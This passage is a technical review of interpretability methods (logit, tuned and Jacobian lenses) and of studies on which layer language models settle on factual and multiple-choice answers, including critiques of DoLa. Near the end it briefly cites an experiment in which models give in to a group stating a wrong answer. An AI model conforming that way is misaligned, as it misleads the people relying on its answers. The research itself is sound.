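Two other measurements do not use the logit lens at the last position. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the answer's first token from the hidden states at the question's subject, such as a person's name. It included only facts whose answer was among the model's top three predictions. Probe accuracy peaked at about 75% of depth in all three models tested on Wikipedia facts, and at roughly similar depths in a wider group of models with 16 to 40 layers.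 When models know the answer, it seems to become most readable at a similar relative depth in different families.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) instead measures which span of layers is most active when a model produces factual tokens such as names and numbers. In the instruction-tuned versions of three models, this was layers 12 to 18 for Llama-3.1-8B, 20 to 26 for Mistral-7B and 12 to 18 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral's span was the latest of the three, although Mistral was the earliest model in Gao's test. The two results need not contradict each other, because a layer can contribute to an answer well before the answer's token ranks highly. But together they give no reason to think that Mistral recalls facts earlier than other models.

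Families may also use different parts of the network for recall. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that attention in the earliest layers contributed more to factual recall than the MLPs did in Qwen-based models, whereas earlier work on GPT-style models had pointed to early MLPs. An answer token could therefore appear at the same layer in two families that recall the fact in different ways.

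### How answers rise in ten models

Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models from seven families, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Pythia, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model TruthfulQA questions after six worked examples and measured the logit-lens probability of correct answers, incorrect answers and the top token at each layer. In each model, the probabilities of correct and incorrect tokens stayed low and then began to rise sharply at the same layer, though that layer differed between models.

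The shared rise matters for interpreting Gao's results, which track only the correct answer. If false answers appear just as late, late emergence reflects when a model promotes possible answers and may have little to do with whether those answers are true.

To investigate the differences between models, Da Silva and colleagues measured how strongly the residual stream resists change. They call the measure apathy:

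A(r, h) = (1 + cos(r, h)) · (‖r‖ − ‖h‖)

Here r is the residual stream, h is the vector that attention or an MLP adds to it, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Apathy is high when h is short compared with r and points in a similar direction, so that adding it changes r little. In some models apathy stayed low for many more layers than in others, and it seemed to start rising at about the same layer as the predicted token.

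They found that no architectural feature explained the patterns, including the number of layers and heads, the type of attention and the size of the vocabulary. This finding also weakens Gao's explanation. They suspected that a second stage of training on higher-quality text might cause the late rise, and tested this on OLMo, an open model with published checkpoints from training. The late rise was already there after 100 billion tokens of the first stage, and the second stage made no clear difference. They also examined Gemma 2 9B separately. Unlike in all the other models, its top token had a probability of nearly 1 even in early layers.

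### Consequences for DoLa

These patterns affect DoLa, a method that Chuang and colleagues published in 2024 to make models more factual. DoLa assumes that later layers add factual knowledge, so that a true answer gains more probability between an early layer and the last one than other tokens do. For each new token, it compares the last layer's probabilities with those at several earlier layers and selects the layer where they differ most by Jensen–Shannon divergence. It then scores each plausible token x by its growth:

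score(x) = log(q_L(x) / q_P(x))

Here q_L is the probability at the last layer and q_P the probability at the selected earlier layer. Suppose "the" rises from 25% to 35% and "Paris" from 1% to 30%. The model would normally choose "the", but DoLa chooses "Paris" because its probability grew thirtyfold. If the competitor is instead "Rome", rising from 1% to 35%, DoLa keeps the wrong answer because "Rome" grew even more. According to Da Silva and colleagues, this second case is typical of TruthfulQA, where correct and incorrect tokens rise together and an early layer gives little information about which is true.

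Their tests support this. With the best settings they found, DoLa raised the MC1 score of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32% and that of Pythia-6.9B from 23% to 26%. The other eight models showed no significant improvement on most measures, and Qwen 2 72B's score fell from 44% to 39%. On FACTOR, a benchmark in which the model chooses the factually correct continuation of a news text, Llama 7B's score rose from 58% to 63%, and the other models' scores changed by no more than 3 percentage points. Chuang and colleagues had tested only the original Llama models.

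Da Silva and colleagues also found a length bias in the original DoLa scores. Whole answers are compared by adding up their token scores. These should be log-probabilities, which are never positive, but the original evaluation added up DoLa's raw scores without first turning them into probabilities. The raw scores were all positive, so every extra token raised an answer's total. If each token scores about 5, an eight-token answer gets about 40 and a three-token answer about 15, regardless of their content. In several TruthfulQA questions, the correct answer is also the longest.

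To measure the effect of the bias alone, they left out DoLa's comparison of layers. They shifted the last layer's logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and scored the answers without softmax. Llama 7B's MC1 score rose from 26% to 32%, the same gain as with DoLa. OLMo's rose from 25% to 34%, although DoLa gave that model no gain when the answers were scored correctly.

Correcting the scores removed only part of DoLa's benefit in Llama 7B. The MC1 score stayed at 32%, while MC2, which measures the share of probability on all the true answers, fell from the 64% that Chuang and colleagues reported to 52%, still above the baseline of 41%. The bias cannot explain DoLa's reported gains on open-ended questions, where the model writes its own answer. For Llama 7B, *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) cites a rise from 26.9% to 40.8%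 in answers that were both true and informative. According to the same paper, evaluation choices can change the size, and sometimes the direction, of such differences.

Gao nevertheless proposes using the share of late answers to choose between DoLa and contrastive activation addition (CAA), which shifts the hidden states by their average difference between truthful and untruthful prompts. On MC1, CAA beat DoLa by 4.3 percentage points in Mistral and 6.0 in Llama, while DoLa beat CAA by 2.2 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Gao infers that DoLa works better when more than about 80% of answers are late. Gao calls the relationship monotonic, but CAA's advantage grows from Mistral (27% late answers) to Llama (71%) before reversing in Qwen. Only Qwen lies above the proposed threshold, and its difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The comparison may also favour CAA, since Gao computed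 its vectors from 256 TruthfulQA pairs and tested on all 817 questions, apparently including the ones in those pairs. DoLa almost always selected layer 0 or 1, and its choice had almost no correlation with the layer at which the answer emerged (r = −0.057).

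## When do models settle on a multiple-choice answer?

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model usually has to output a letter such as "B". Studies disagree widely about the layer at which the answer emerges. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that four models settled on a letter abruptly, between 56% and 80% of the way through their layers. Gao reports that 98.2% of correct answers on MMLU stayed outside the top ten until the last layer. The two studies probably followed different tokens. Other experiments suggest that a model chooses an option some layers before that option's letter ranks highly.

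### The hard decision layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave each model 100 questions from each of four datasets. CommonsenseQA covers everyday reasoning, QASC requires combining scientific facts, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions. Every question had four options. The prompt contained no worked examples, asked for only the letter, and ended with "The correct option is: (", so the natural next token was a letter.

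They call the layer of steepest improvement the hard decision layer. It is where the letter that the model eventually output gains most in average rank among the four letters. On CommonsenseQA, the results were:

| Model | Layers | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy from it onwards | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 18 (56%) | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 (63%) | 45% | 68% | 76% |
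| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 25 (69%) | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 40 | 32 (80%) | 30% | 56% | 72% |

All four models are instruction-tuned. Qwen's accuracy rose by 61 percentage points, from about chance to its final value. Mistral's accuracy was already well above 25% before its hard decision layer, and Llama and Granite gained another 16 or 17 points after theirs. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that developers could remove the later layers without losing accuracy on such tasks, but of these results, only Qwen's support that.

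The paper describes the accuracy figures inconsistently, as averages over many layers in one place and as values at two adjacent layers in another. The average ranks are a better test of how sudden the change was, because they come from the hard decision layer and the one just before it. A random order would give an average rank of 2.5. In Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the eventual answer's average rank went from 2.42 to 1.01 in a single layer, so that answer ranked first on almost every question. In Llama on MMLU-Pro, the average rank went only from 2.72 to 1.97, so another letter was often still ahead.

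Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe the layer as fixed for each model. It was the same on all four datasets in Qwen and Mistral, but on SuperGPQA it moved from layer 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. Llama answered only 32% of a sample of 100 SuperGPQA questions correctly, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

They also fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 questions from each dataset and concluded that this did not move the layer. That held in seven of eight cases, the exception again being Llama on SuperGPQA, where the layer returned from 23 to 18. On CommonsenseQA, fine-tuning raised Llama's final accuracy from 80% to 86% but left its accuracy from layer 18 onwards at about 60%, so the improvement came from late layers.

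The change also happened at the same layer with three, four or five options, and when numbers or Roman numerals replaced the letters. Roman numerals made it less sharp. Qwen's accuracy on QASC with letters was 70% from layer 25 onwards and 72% at the end, compared with 57% and 77% with Roman numerals. In Llama, accuracy before layer 18 was 28% with letters but over 40% with numbers or Roman numerals, so some information about the answer was readable earlier with those labels.

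An accuracy of 25% in the early layers does not mean that those layers rank the letters at random. A layer that ranked "A" first for every question would also be right 25% of the time if the correct answers were evenly distributed.

### How the letters reach the top ranks

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to rank the answer letters against the full vocabulary, not only against one another. They tested four base models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) with four worked examples in each prompt. On MMLU, all four letters usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the layers, which Gupta and colleagues call option collection. The choice among the letters came later. In Pythia, the leading letter kept changing in the middle layers, with some preference for "A". When the task was to label sentences as positive or negative, "positive" stayed ahead on average until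 the last layer, whichever answer was right.

They tested this account with activation patching between the two tasks:

1. They ran the model on a sentiment prompt and saved the hidden state at the last position after each layer.
2. They ran the model on an MMLU question and, at one chosen layer, replaced the state at the last position with the sentiment state from the same layer.
3. They let the remaining layers run and recorded whether the output was an MMLU letter, a sentiment label or something else.
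4. They repeated the test for every layer.

After a replacement in an early layer, the model still output one of the MMLU letters. The later layers could read the MMLU question from earlier positions in the prompt, and enough layers remained to collect the right options. After a replacement in a later layer, the model answered an MMLU question with "positive" or "negative".

The change happened at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked only the valid options at the top, which for MMLU meant the four letters in the top four places. This held in three models but not in Llama3-8B, where the lens predicted a later layer than the one where the change happened. On sentiment prompts, "neutral" often ranked in the top two although it was not an option, and on MMLU prompts a lowercase letter sometimes ranked in the top four. Both tokens suggest that the model had identified the kind of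 answer required before the valid options alone filled the top ranks.

The patching test shows when the set of possible answers is fixed at the last position. It does not show that the model selects one of them afterwards, because a sentiment state copied from a late layer may already encode the choice of "positive". Separating the two steps requires prompts with the same options but different correct letters.

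### How attention selects the letter

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) took questions that a model answered correctly both when the right option was labelled "A" and when it was labelled "B". They then copied the last position's hidden state from the "B" version into the "A" version, one layer at a time.

In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, copying the state from layer 24 changed the output to "B". Copying from earlier layers had little effect, and the layers after 24 did not reverse the change. Layer 24 was decisive both in HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and in a much easier task where it only had to copy the answer from questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" A single attention head in layer 24 was responsible for the effect.

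The letter appeared in the logit lens somewhat later, with its logit rising most at layers 26 and 29, two and five layers after the state that determined the answer. The MLPs raised all four letters about equally, while attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 separated the correct letter from the others. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads contributed noticeably.

When the options carried the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to "A", "B", "C" and "D", although none of them was a label in the prompt. It switched to the correct symbol at layer 29. A Qwen model with 28 layers made the same switch at layer 23. In patching experiments, states copied from prompts with the unusual labels also changed Olmo's output to the new symbol only from layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the symbol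 found there. An "A" in a middle-layer reading may therefore mean "the first option" rather than the letter itself.

Other work also suggests that models select an option and produce its label in separate steps. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues identified "correct letter heads" in DeepMind's Chinchilla model. These attention heads attend from the last position to the label of the chosen option and copy its letter. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes a different group, "decision heads", which attend mainly to the text of the options and pass on which one the model has selected.

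### Choosing an option before its letter

The lens and patching results described so far all come from the last position in the prompt. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) also examined earlier positions, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes on school science questions to identify the winning option from a hidden state. At the line break after the last option, which comes before the word "Answer", the probes succeeded in the middle layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", they succeeded only in later layers.

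The first option is normally labeled "A", so a probe that identifies the answer could be detecting either the option or its letter. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the labels while keeping the option texts in place. If the correct text comes first but is now labeled "C", a probe that detects the option still indicates the first one, while a probe that detects the letter indicates "C". At the line break, the probes still identified the correct option's place in the list but not its new letter. In the late layers at the answer position, they identified the new letter but not the place. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option and then connect it to its letter, which they call binding.

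The patching results support part of this account. Changing the state along the directions the probe used had almost no effect on the output at the final line break, but a large effect at the last token, "(". The model may therefore not use the information the probe found at the line break, or may use it in a different form.

Changes at the line breaks after individual options had more effect. Another probe detected whether the option just before each line break was correct. Wong and colleagues used this probe to transfer only the correctness signal between two prompts whose right answers had different letters. This made a wrong option appear correct and the right one appear wrong. When the two prompts differed only in their labels, the transfer closed 87% of the gap in the target letter's logit in Llama and 45% in Qwen. The models therefore seem to mark whether each option is correct as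 they read it, and to use those marks to answer.

Wong and colleagues instead infer that the signal is linked to the letter, because the transfer worked when they matched options by letter but not by text. However, matching by text copies the signal from the correct option onto an option that is already correct, which should change little. The result fits equally well with a model that marks the correct option and later looks up its letter. Both models were fairly small and the questions were easy, so the order of the steps could differ on harder questions.

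### Preferences for particular letters

A letter can also score higher than the others because the model is biased toward it. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models for this bias. On MMLU questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters, the original Llama 30B chose "A" 35% of the time and "D" 16%. Moving every correct answer to "A" raised the model's accuracy from 53% to 68%, and moving them all to "D" lowered it to 41%.

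The model might have preferred either the letter "A" or whichever option came first. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and had models choose among the answer texts. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation in accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 5.5 to 1.0 percentage points. When they kept the letters but shuffled them, so that "A" could label any position, the standard deviation was still 5.1 points. Most of this model's bias was therefore a preference for letters, though some other models also favoured certain positions.

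A model's preference for certain option letters matters most when the model is unsure. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on the same questions with the options rotated through every position. A model was more likely to change its chosen option when its two leading options had similar probabilities. On four-option questions, the answers that changed also tended towards the letters the model generally preferred.

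Larger models tend to have less position bias, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers moved the correct answer to each letter in turn across MMLU and compared accuracy. Without worked examples, the gap between the best and worst letters was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points, while asking the model to reason step by step reduced the gap to 5.1. The layer studies used fairly small models that answered immediately, and both conditions tend to increase the bias.

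A preference for "A" in the middle layers makes answers labelled "A" appear to emerge early. Besides the case in Pythia, Wiegreffe and colleagues found an early preference for "A" at layer 20 of their Qwen model, which they suggest may reflect how common the token is. They controlled for this by moving the correct answer among the four positions, and found similar patterns for all four letters in Olmo and Llama. The hard decision layer is calculated without this control, so part of the rank improvement it measures could come from letter preferences that begin or end at that layer.

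### Why Gao finds almost no early answers on MMLU

Gao tested the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 MMLU questions from 24 subjects, using the same top-ten criterion as on TruthfulQA. The average emergence layer was 27.9 of 28. Gao's explanation is that MMLU mainly tests memorised knowledge, which emerges later than answers a model can compute.

This explanation does not work if the tracked token was a letter. Once a model has collected the options, all four letters are in the top ten, and the correct one is among them even if the model is guessing. In a prompt that reliably leads the model to answer with a letter, nearly every question should meet Gao's criterion before the last layer. The studies differ in several other ways as well:

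| Study | Models | What it follows | Compared with | Worked examples | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Instruction-tuned | Letter | Other option letters | None | Logit lens |
| Gupta and colleagues | Base | Letter | Full vocabulary | Four | Tuned lens |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | Letter | Full vocabulary and other letters | Three, or none | Logit lens, patching |
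| Wong and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | Winning option or its letter | Other options | None shown | Probe, patching |
| Gao | Base | First token of the answer | Full vocabulary | Not stated | Logit lens |

Gao does not give the MMLU prompt or say whether "the answer" was the letter or the text of the correct option. The text is more likely, since Gao's general method follows the first token of the correct answer. If the prompt listed the options, the model would tend to output a letter, and the first word of the correct option's text would rank below that letter and many other tokens. If the prompt did not list them, the model could begin its reply in many ways, as on TruthfulQA, and some exam questions make little sense without their options. In either case, the late share would probably be high even for answers that the model knew.

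Gao may also have tracked the wrong token for the letter, since the letter with a space before it and the letter without one are different tokens. After a prompt ending in "(", the model should output the letter without a space, while after "is:" it should often output the letter with one. A study that tracks the wrong token could miss a letter that already ranks first.

The number of worked examples may also matter. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that, after three examples, Olmo's last layers gave the correct letter nearly all the probability. Without examples, the letter's probability did not rise far above the rest of the vocabulary's, although the model's accuracy was similar. A base model given no examples is probably even less likely to begin its answer with a letter.

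The choice of lens probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, but Wiegreffe and colleagues saw answer letters with the plain logit lens at layer 20 of 28 in a smaller Qwen2.5 model.

### What the emergence of a letter measures

When a letter enters the top ten tokens in the full vocabulary, the model has probably determined which kind of token to output. This is weak evidence about the answer, because the wrong letters enter at about the same time.

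A letter's lead over the other letters is better evidence of a choice, but the model may choose before that lead appears. In Olmo, the state at layer 24 determined the answer before the letter's largest rises at layers 26 and 29. The hard decision layer may likewise be where attention brings an already chosen option to the last position. In Qwen, it was layer 25 for both CommonsenseQA, where the model got 86% right, and SuperGPQA, where it got 41% right. It should come later for harder questions if the model works out the answer there.

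Neither measure establishes that the model can answer correctly. Llama's letters showed a hard decision layer on SuperGPQA even though its accuracy was close to guessing. Conversely, in the colour-copying task, every model that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested could output the correct colour word, but some could not reliably pick the matching letter. The base version of Olmo 7B learned to pick the letter between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, when its accuracy on the task rose from near chance to nearly 100%. At some of these checkpoints it still did poorly on harder datasets.

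To find the layer where a model chooses an answer, researchers would need to track the option it selects while varying the order and labels of the options, and to include token positions before the last one. They would need a different test to find where the model first has the knowledge to make that choice, because a model also outputs a letter when it is guessing.

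## Does the emergence layer depend on the lens?

The choice of lens can move the emergence layer by a large part of the model's depth. Researchers at Anthropic applied three lenses to the same hidden states of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it completed a prompt with the word "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of depth onwards. The logit lens gave only uninterpretable fragments, such as "vah" and "valea", before 58% of depth. All three lenses agreed in the last few layers, so some findings about late answers hold with any of them.

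### Representational drift

The logit lens can miss an answer when a middle layer stores it in different coordinates from the last layer, as happened with "Paris" in the toy model. Belrose and colleagues call this change in coordinates between layers representational drift. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, explain that it can happen because each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to match the unembedding matrix.

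Belrose and colleagues measured drift in Pythia-12B by comparing the layers' covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together. Two dimensions with unusually large variance, introduced at layer 4, dominated the comparison. The drift looked smooth only after the researchers removed them.

### The tuned lens

To correct for drift, Belrose and colleagues trained a separate translation for each layer:

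logits at layer ℓ = W_U · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ converts the hidden state into the final layer's coordinates. The vector b_ℓ represents what the later layers add on average, and the logit lens sets this vector to zero. In the toy model, a matrix that swaps the two numbers would turn (3, 1) into (1, 3), so "Paris" would already rank first at that layer.

Training changes only A_ℓ and b_ℓ and leaves the model as it is. The aim is to make the lens's distribution, q, match the model's final distribution, p, by minimising the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

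KL(p, q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and large when the lens gives low probability to tokens that have high probability under the model. Because the target is the model's own output, not the correct next word, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model hasn't learned. Each translation starts as the plain logit lens and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set takes less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

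Belrose and colleagues used the same divergence to measure the logit lens's bias. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens at a given layer and once for the final output. An inaccurate lens could still match the final averages if its errors cancelled out, but the logit lens's averages diverged from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the average outputs of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B diverge by only 0.0068 bits. The logit lens therefore overrates some tokens and underrates others across all kinds of text, so an answer token may rank low in the middle layers simply because the lens underrates it.

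The tuned lens had far less bias than the logit lens and made better predictions in every model family tested. It also worked on GPT-Neo and BLOOM, where the logit lens had largely failed.

A trained lens might rely on features that correlate with the output but that the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal changed the lens's output most. They then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. The lens therefore relies on features that the model uses, although the model may use them for a different step. For example, a feature that represents Mars could affect both the lens's prediction of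 "red" and the model's eventual answer, even if no layer has yet computed the colour.

Changing the lens can also change which questions seem to need the most layers. Belrose and colleagues compared each question's saturation layer in Pythia-12B with the point in training at which the model's answer settled, assuming that harder questions take longer on both measures. On QQP, a dataset of paired questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. The negative correlation means that questions the model learned later tended to have earlier saturation layers. The tuned lens gave the stronger correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

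### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that measures how small changes to a hidden state affect the output. If h_ℓ,t is the state after layer ℓ at position t, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the resulting change in the final state at position t′. The lens uses the average of these matrices:

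J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average, E, covers many prompts, every position t in each prompt, and every position t′ from t onwards. The reading is then

logits at layer ℓ = W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, I, the formula becomes the logit lens. Using the logit lens therefore amounts to assuming that later layers pass every small change to the end unaltered. No layers follow the last one, so J = I is exact there and both lenses give the model's actual output.

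In the toy model, the layer that restores the order turns any state (a, b) into (b, a). A small increase in a increases the second final number by the same amount and doesn't change the first. The Jacobian is therefore the matrix that swaps the two numbers, and the Jacobian lens ranks "Paris" first without any training on the model's predictions.

Averaging over prompts separates a concept's general effect from its use in one particular text. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, though the lens already outperformed the other two with 10. They include later positions because a model often retrieves information before it needs it. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", although the next word is "plays". Nanda attributes most of the lens's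 measured advantage to including later positions, since versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

A high rank in the Jacobian lens means the state tends, across many contexts, to make the model produce the token now or later. In the logit lens, it means the token would come next if the remaining layers added nothing. The two lenses therefore define emergence differently, even with the same top-ten criterion.

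The tuned lens can differ from the Jacobian lens for another reason. Suppose that one number in the hidden state, m, is 1 in prompts that involve Mars and 0 in all others, and that a later layer adds 10 to the logit of "red" whenever m is above 0.5. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it learns to give "red" a high score when m is 1, and it reads "red" from a state that contains only "Mars". The Jacobian lens measures the effect of a small increase in m, say from 1 to 1.01. This doesn't change the logit of "red", because m was already above 0.5, but the residual stream carries the extra 0.01 of "Mars" to the end, so the Jacobian lens reads "Mars".

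Real layers rarely respond so abruptly. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the Jacobian lens to the best linear prediction of the output. The two coincide if hidden states follow a normal distribution, by a result called Stein's lemma. In the example, m would then vary continuously, and for some prompts it would be so close to 0.5 that a small increase switches "red" on. The effect of a small increase in m, averaged over all prompts, would equal the slope of the trained map. The two methods give different results when hidden states are not normally distributed and later layers are nonlinear.

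### One prompt read with three lenses

In Anthropic's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars, which the prompt did not name, before it could answer "red". Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so each layer's number is also its depth as a percentage.

| Lens | Top-ranked tokens, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Fragments below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
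| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
| Jacobian lens | "color" in the early middle layers, then "Mars", then "red" |

The logit and Jacobian lenses found "Mars" and "red" in roughly the same upper layers. They differed mainly in earlier layers, where the logit lens missed "color". The tuned lens placed "red" at least 20 percentage points earlier than the logit lens did, and ranked it above "Mars" throughout.

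Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens detects what kind of token is coming and then gives the most likely token of that kind. On a prompt containing a protein sequence, it ranked the next letter of the sequence first, and on a line of poetry it ranked whitespace first. "Red" at layer 38 could therefore be a good guess for a question about a planet's colour. A matching prompt about Neptune, where the right answer is "blue", would test this. If the tuned lens also gave "red" at layer 38 on that prompt, the early reading would be weak evidence that the model had found the answer.

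### Intermediate concepts and next tokens

Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts where a known intermediate concept appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. They counted the concept as recovered if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for many values of k into one score. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step facts and word associations, and larger for translation, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens scored lowest overall and recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry. In those two sets the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token had little chance of showing the concept.

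These scores count recovery at any layer, so they can't be used to compare emergence layers. A lens that recovers "Mars" at layer 40 scores the same as one that recovers it at layer 80.

The lenses ranked differently at predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens, which is trained for this task, was the most accurate at every depth. The Jacobian lens was the least accurate, and through most of the model its distribution was further from the final output than the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they designed the lens to show what a state contains, not to predict the output.

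They also measured how often the lenses agreed on the top token in ordinary text. Up to layer 33, almost no readings matched. Between about layers 38 and 58, the Jacobian lens began to find intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly missed. From layer 62 to 92, those two lenses increasingly agreed, while the tuned lens continued to predict the upcoming output. In the last few layers, all three gave nearly the same result. Some of this final agreement is automatic because little computation remains for a lens to correct for.

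### Differences between models

The gap between the lenses varies by model. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article on the method, applies both lenses to the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The logit lens showed the answer, "eight", at layer 29.

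In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) made a more systematic comparison in four models. They used two-hop facts, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, and looked for the unstated country among the top 100 tokens at the last position of the prompt. They fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before running its final tests. The facts were part of an experiment on whether models give in to a group that states a wrong answer. In comparison conversations, the group agreed with the model.

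In two Qwen models, the Jacobian lens found the intermediate step many layers before the logit lens did. In Gemma-4-E4B, both found it near the output, at about the same depth. Llama-3.1-8B was in between. When the group agreed with the model, the Jacobian lens found the step in layers 17 to 23 more often than an unrelated name. The difference was 52 percentage points, compared with 7 for the logit lens. However, for Llama and the larger Qwen model, Ni and Zou had chosen the layers partly because the Jacobian lens did better there on a separate set of questions. The results for those two models are therefore weaker evidence of how common such an advantage is.

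The comparison also depends on the top-100 cutoff. In conversations where the model had given in, Ni and Zou dropped the cutoff and compared the rank of the correct intermediate step with that of an unrelated name. The Jacobian lens then kept its advantage over the logit lens in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, lost it in Qwen3.6-27B, and did slightly worse in Gemma. The logit lens had often ranked the correct step above the unrelated name, but outside the top 100. The cutoff can therefore make the logit lens appear to detect a concept later than it does.

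### Attempts to reproduce the advantage

An independent test in 2026 found no advantage for the Jacobian lens over the logit lens in GPT-2. The test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model would output next. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its median rank for the token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's median stayed between 1 and 43 at all layers. In GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did better at only one of 23 layers, by a single rank.

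One objection is that the test used next-token prediction, the task on which Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens did worst. The test did not measure whether either lens could recover an unstated concept. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less drift for another lens to correct.

The same test also scored the lenses on the five tokens after the next one, and this result is harder to dismiss. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens gave these tokens probabilities several thousand times lower than the logit lens did, even though it averages over later positions and might be expected to do well on them. Predicting the exact words of a text is a different task from finding a concept such as "Mars", but the result argues against treating the Jacobian lens as a general predictor of what the model will write.

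The result also depended on how the author fitted the lens. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each fitting prompt improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, although the logit lens still did much better. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that Anthropic's published code leaves out the first 16 tokens because hidden states there have atypical statistics.

Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, ran a better-matched replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They fitted the lens to Qwen3.6-27B on 25 prompts and wrote new test questions for the intermediate concepts. The results for translation and misspelled words held up. Scores for word associations were low, but Nanda counts this result as a success because the test accepted only one correct word and related words ranked highly. Results for multi-step facts were ambiguous, and the replication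 failed on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda suggests that errors in the replication or the model's weaker abilities may explain the failures. The tutorial *The Jacobian lens* reports that the lens beat the logit lens on all six types of task in a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, so small size alone probably doesn't explain the GPT-2 result.

Later versions of the Jacobian lens again change the layers in which some concepts appear. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a filtered version that recovered more intermediate concepts on five of six tasks in Qwen3-8B and showed some of them in earlier layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the J++-lens, which averages the Jacobians separately for eight groups of similar hidden states and weights the groups by how well they reveal known intermediate steps. When they used both this lens and the ordinary Jacobian lens to identify hidden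 behaviours from changes in a model's weights, the J++-lens improved the results in all 12 settings. The ordinary lens rarely improved the ranking combined over all layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

### Which claims about lateness survive

An emergence layer depends partly on how much computation the lens performs. Running all the remaining layers on the hidden states of layer 1 produces the model's answer, so a sufficiently powerful lens could find every answer at layer 1. The tuned lens is much simpler than that, but its trained map can still turn "Mars" into "red". When it gives the answer at an early layer, the answer is predictable from the hidden state there, but the model may not have computed it yet.

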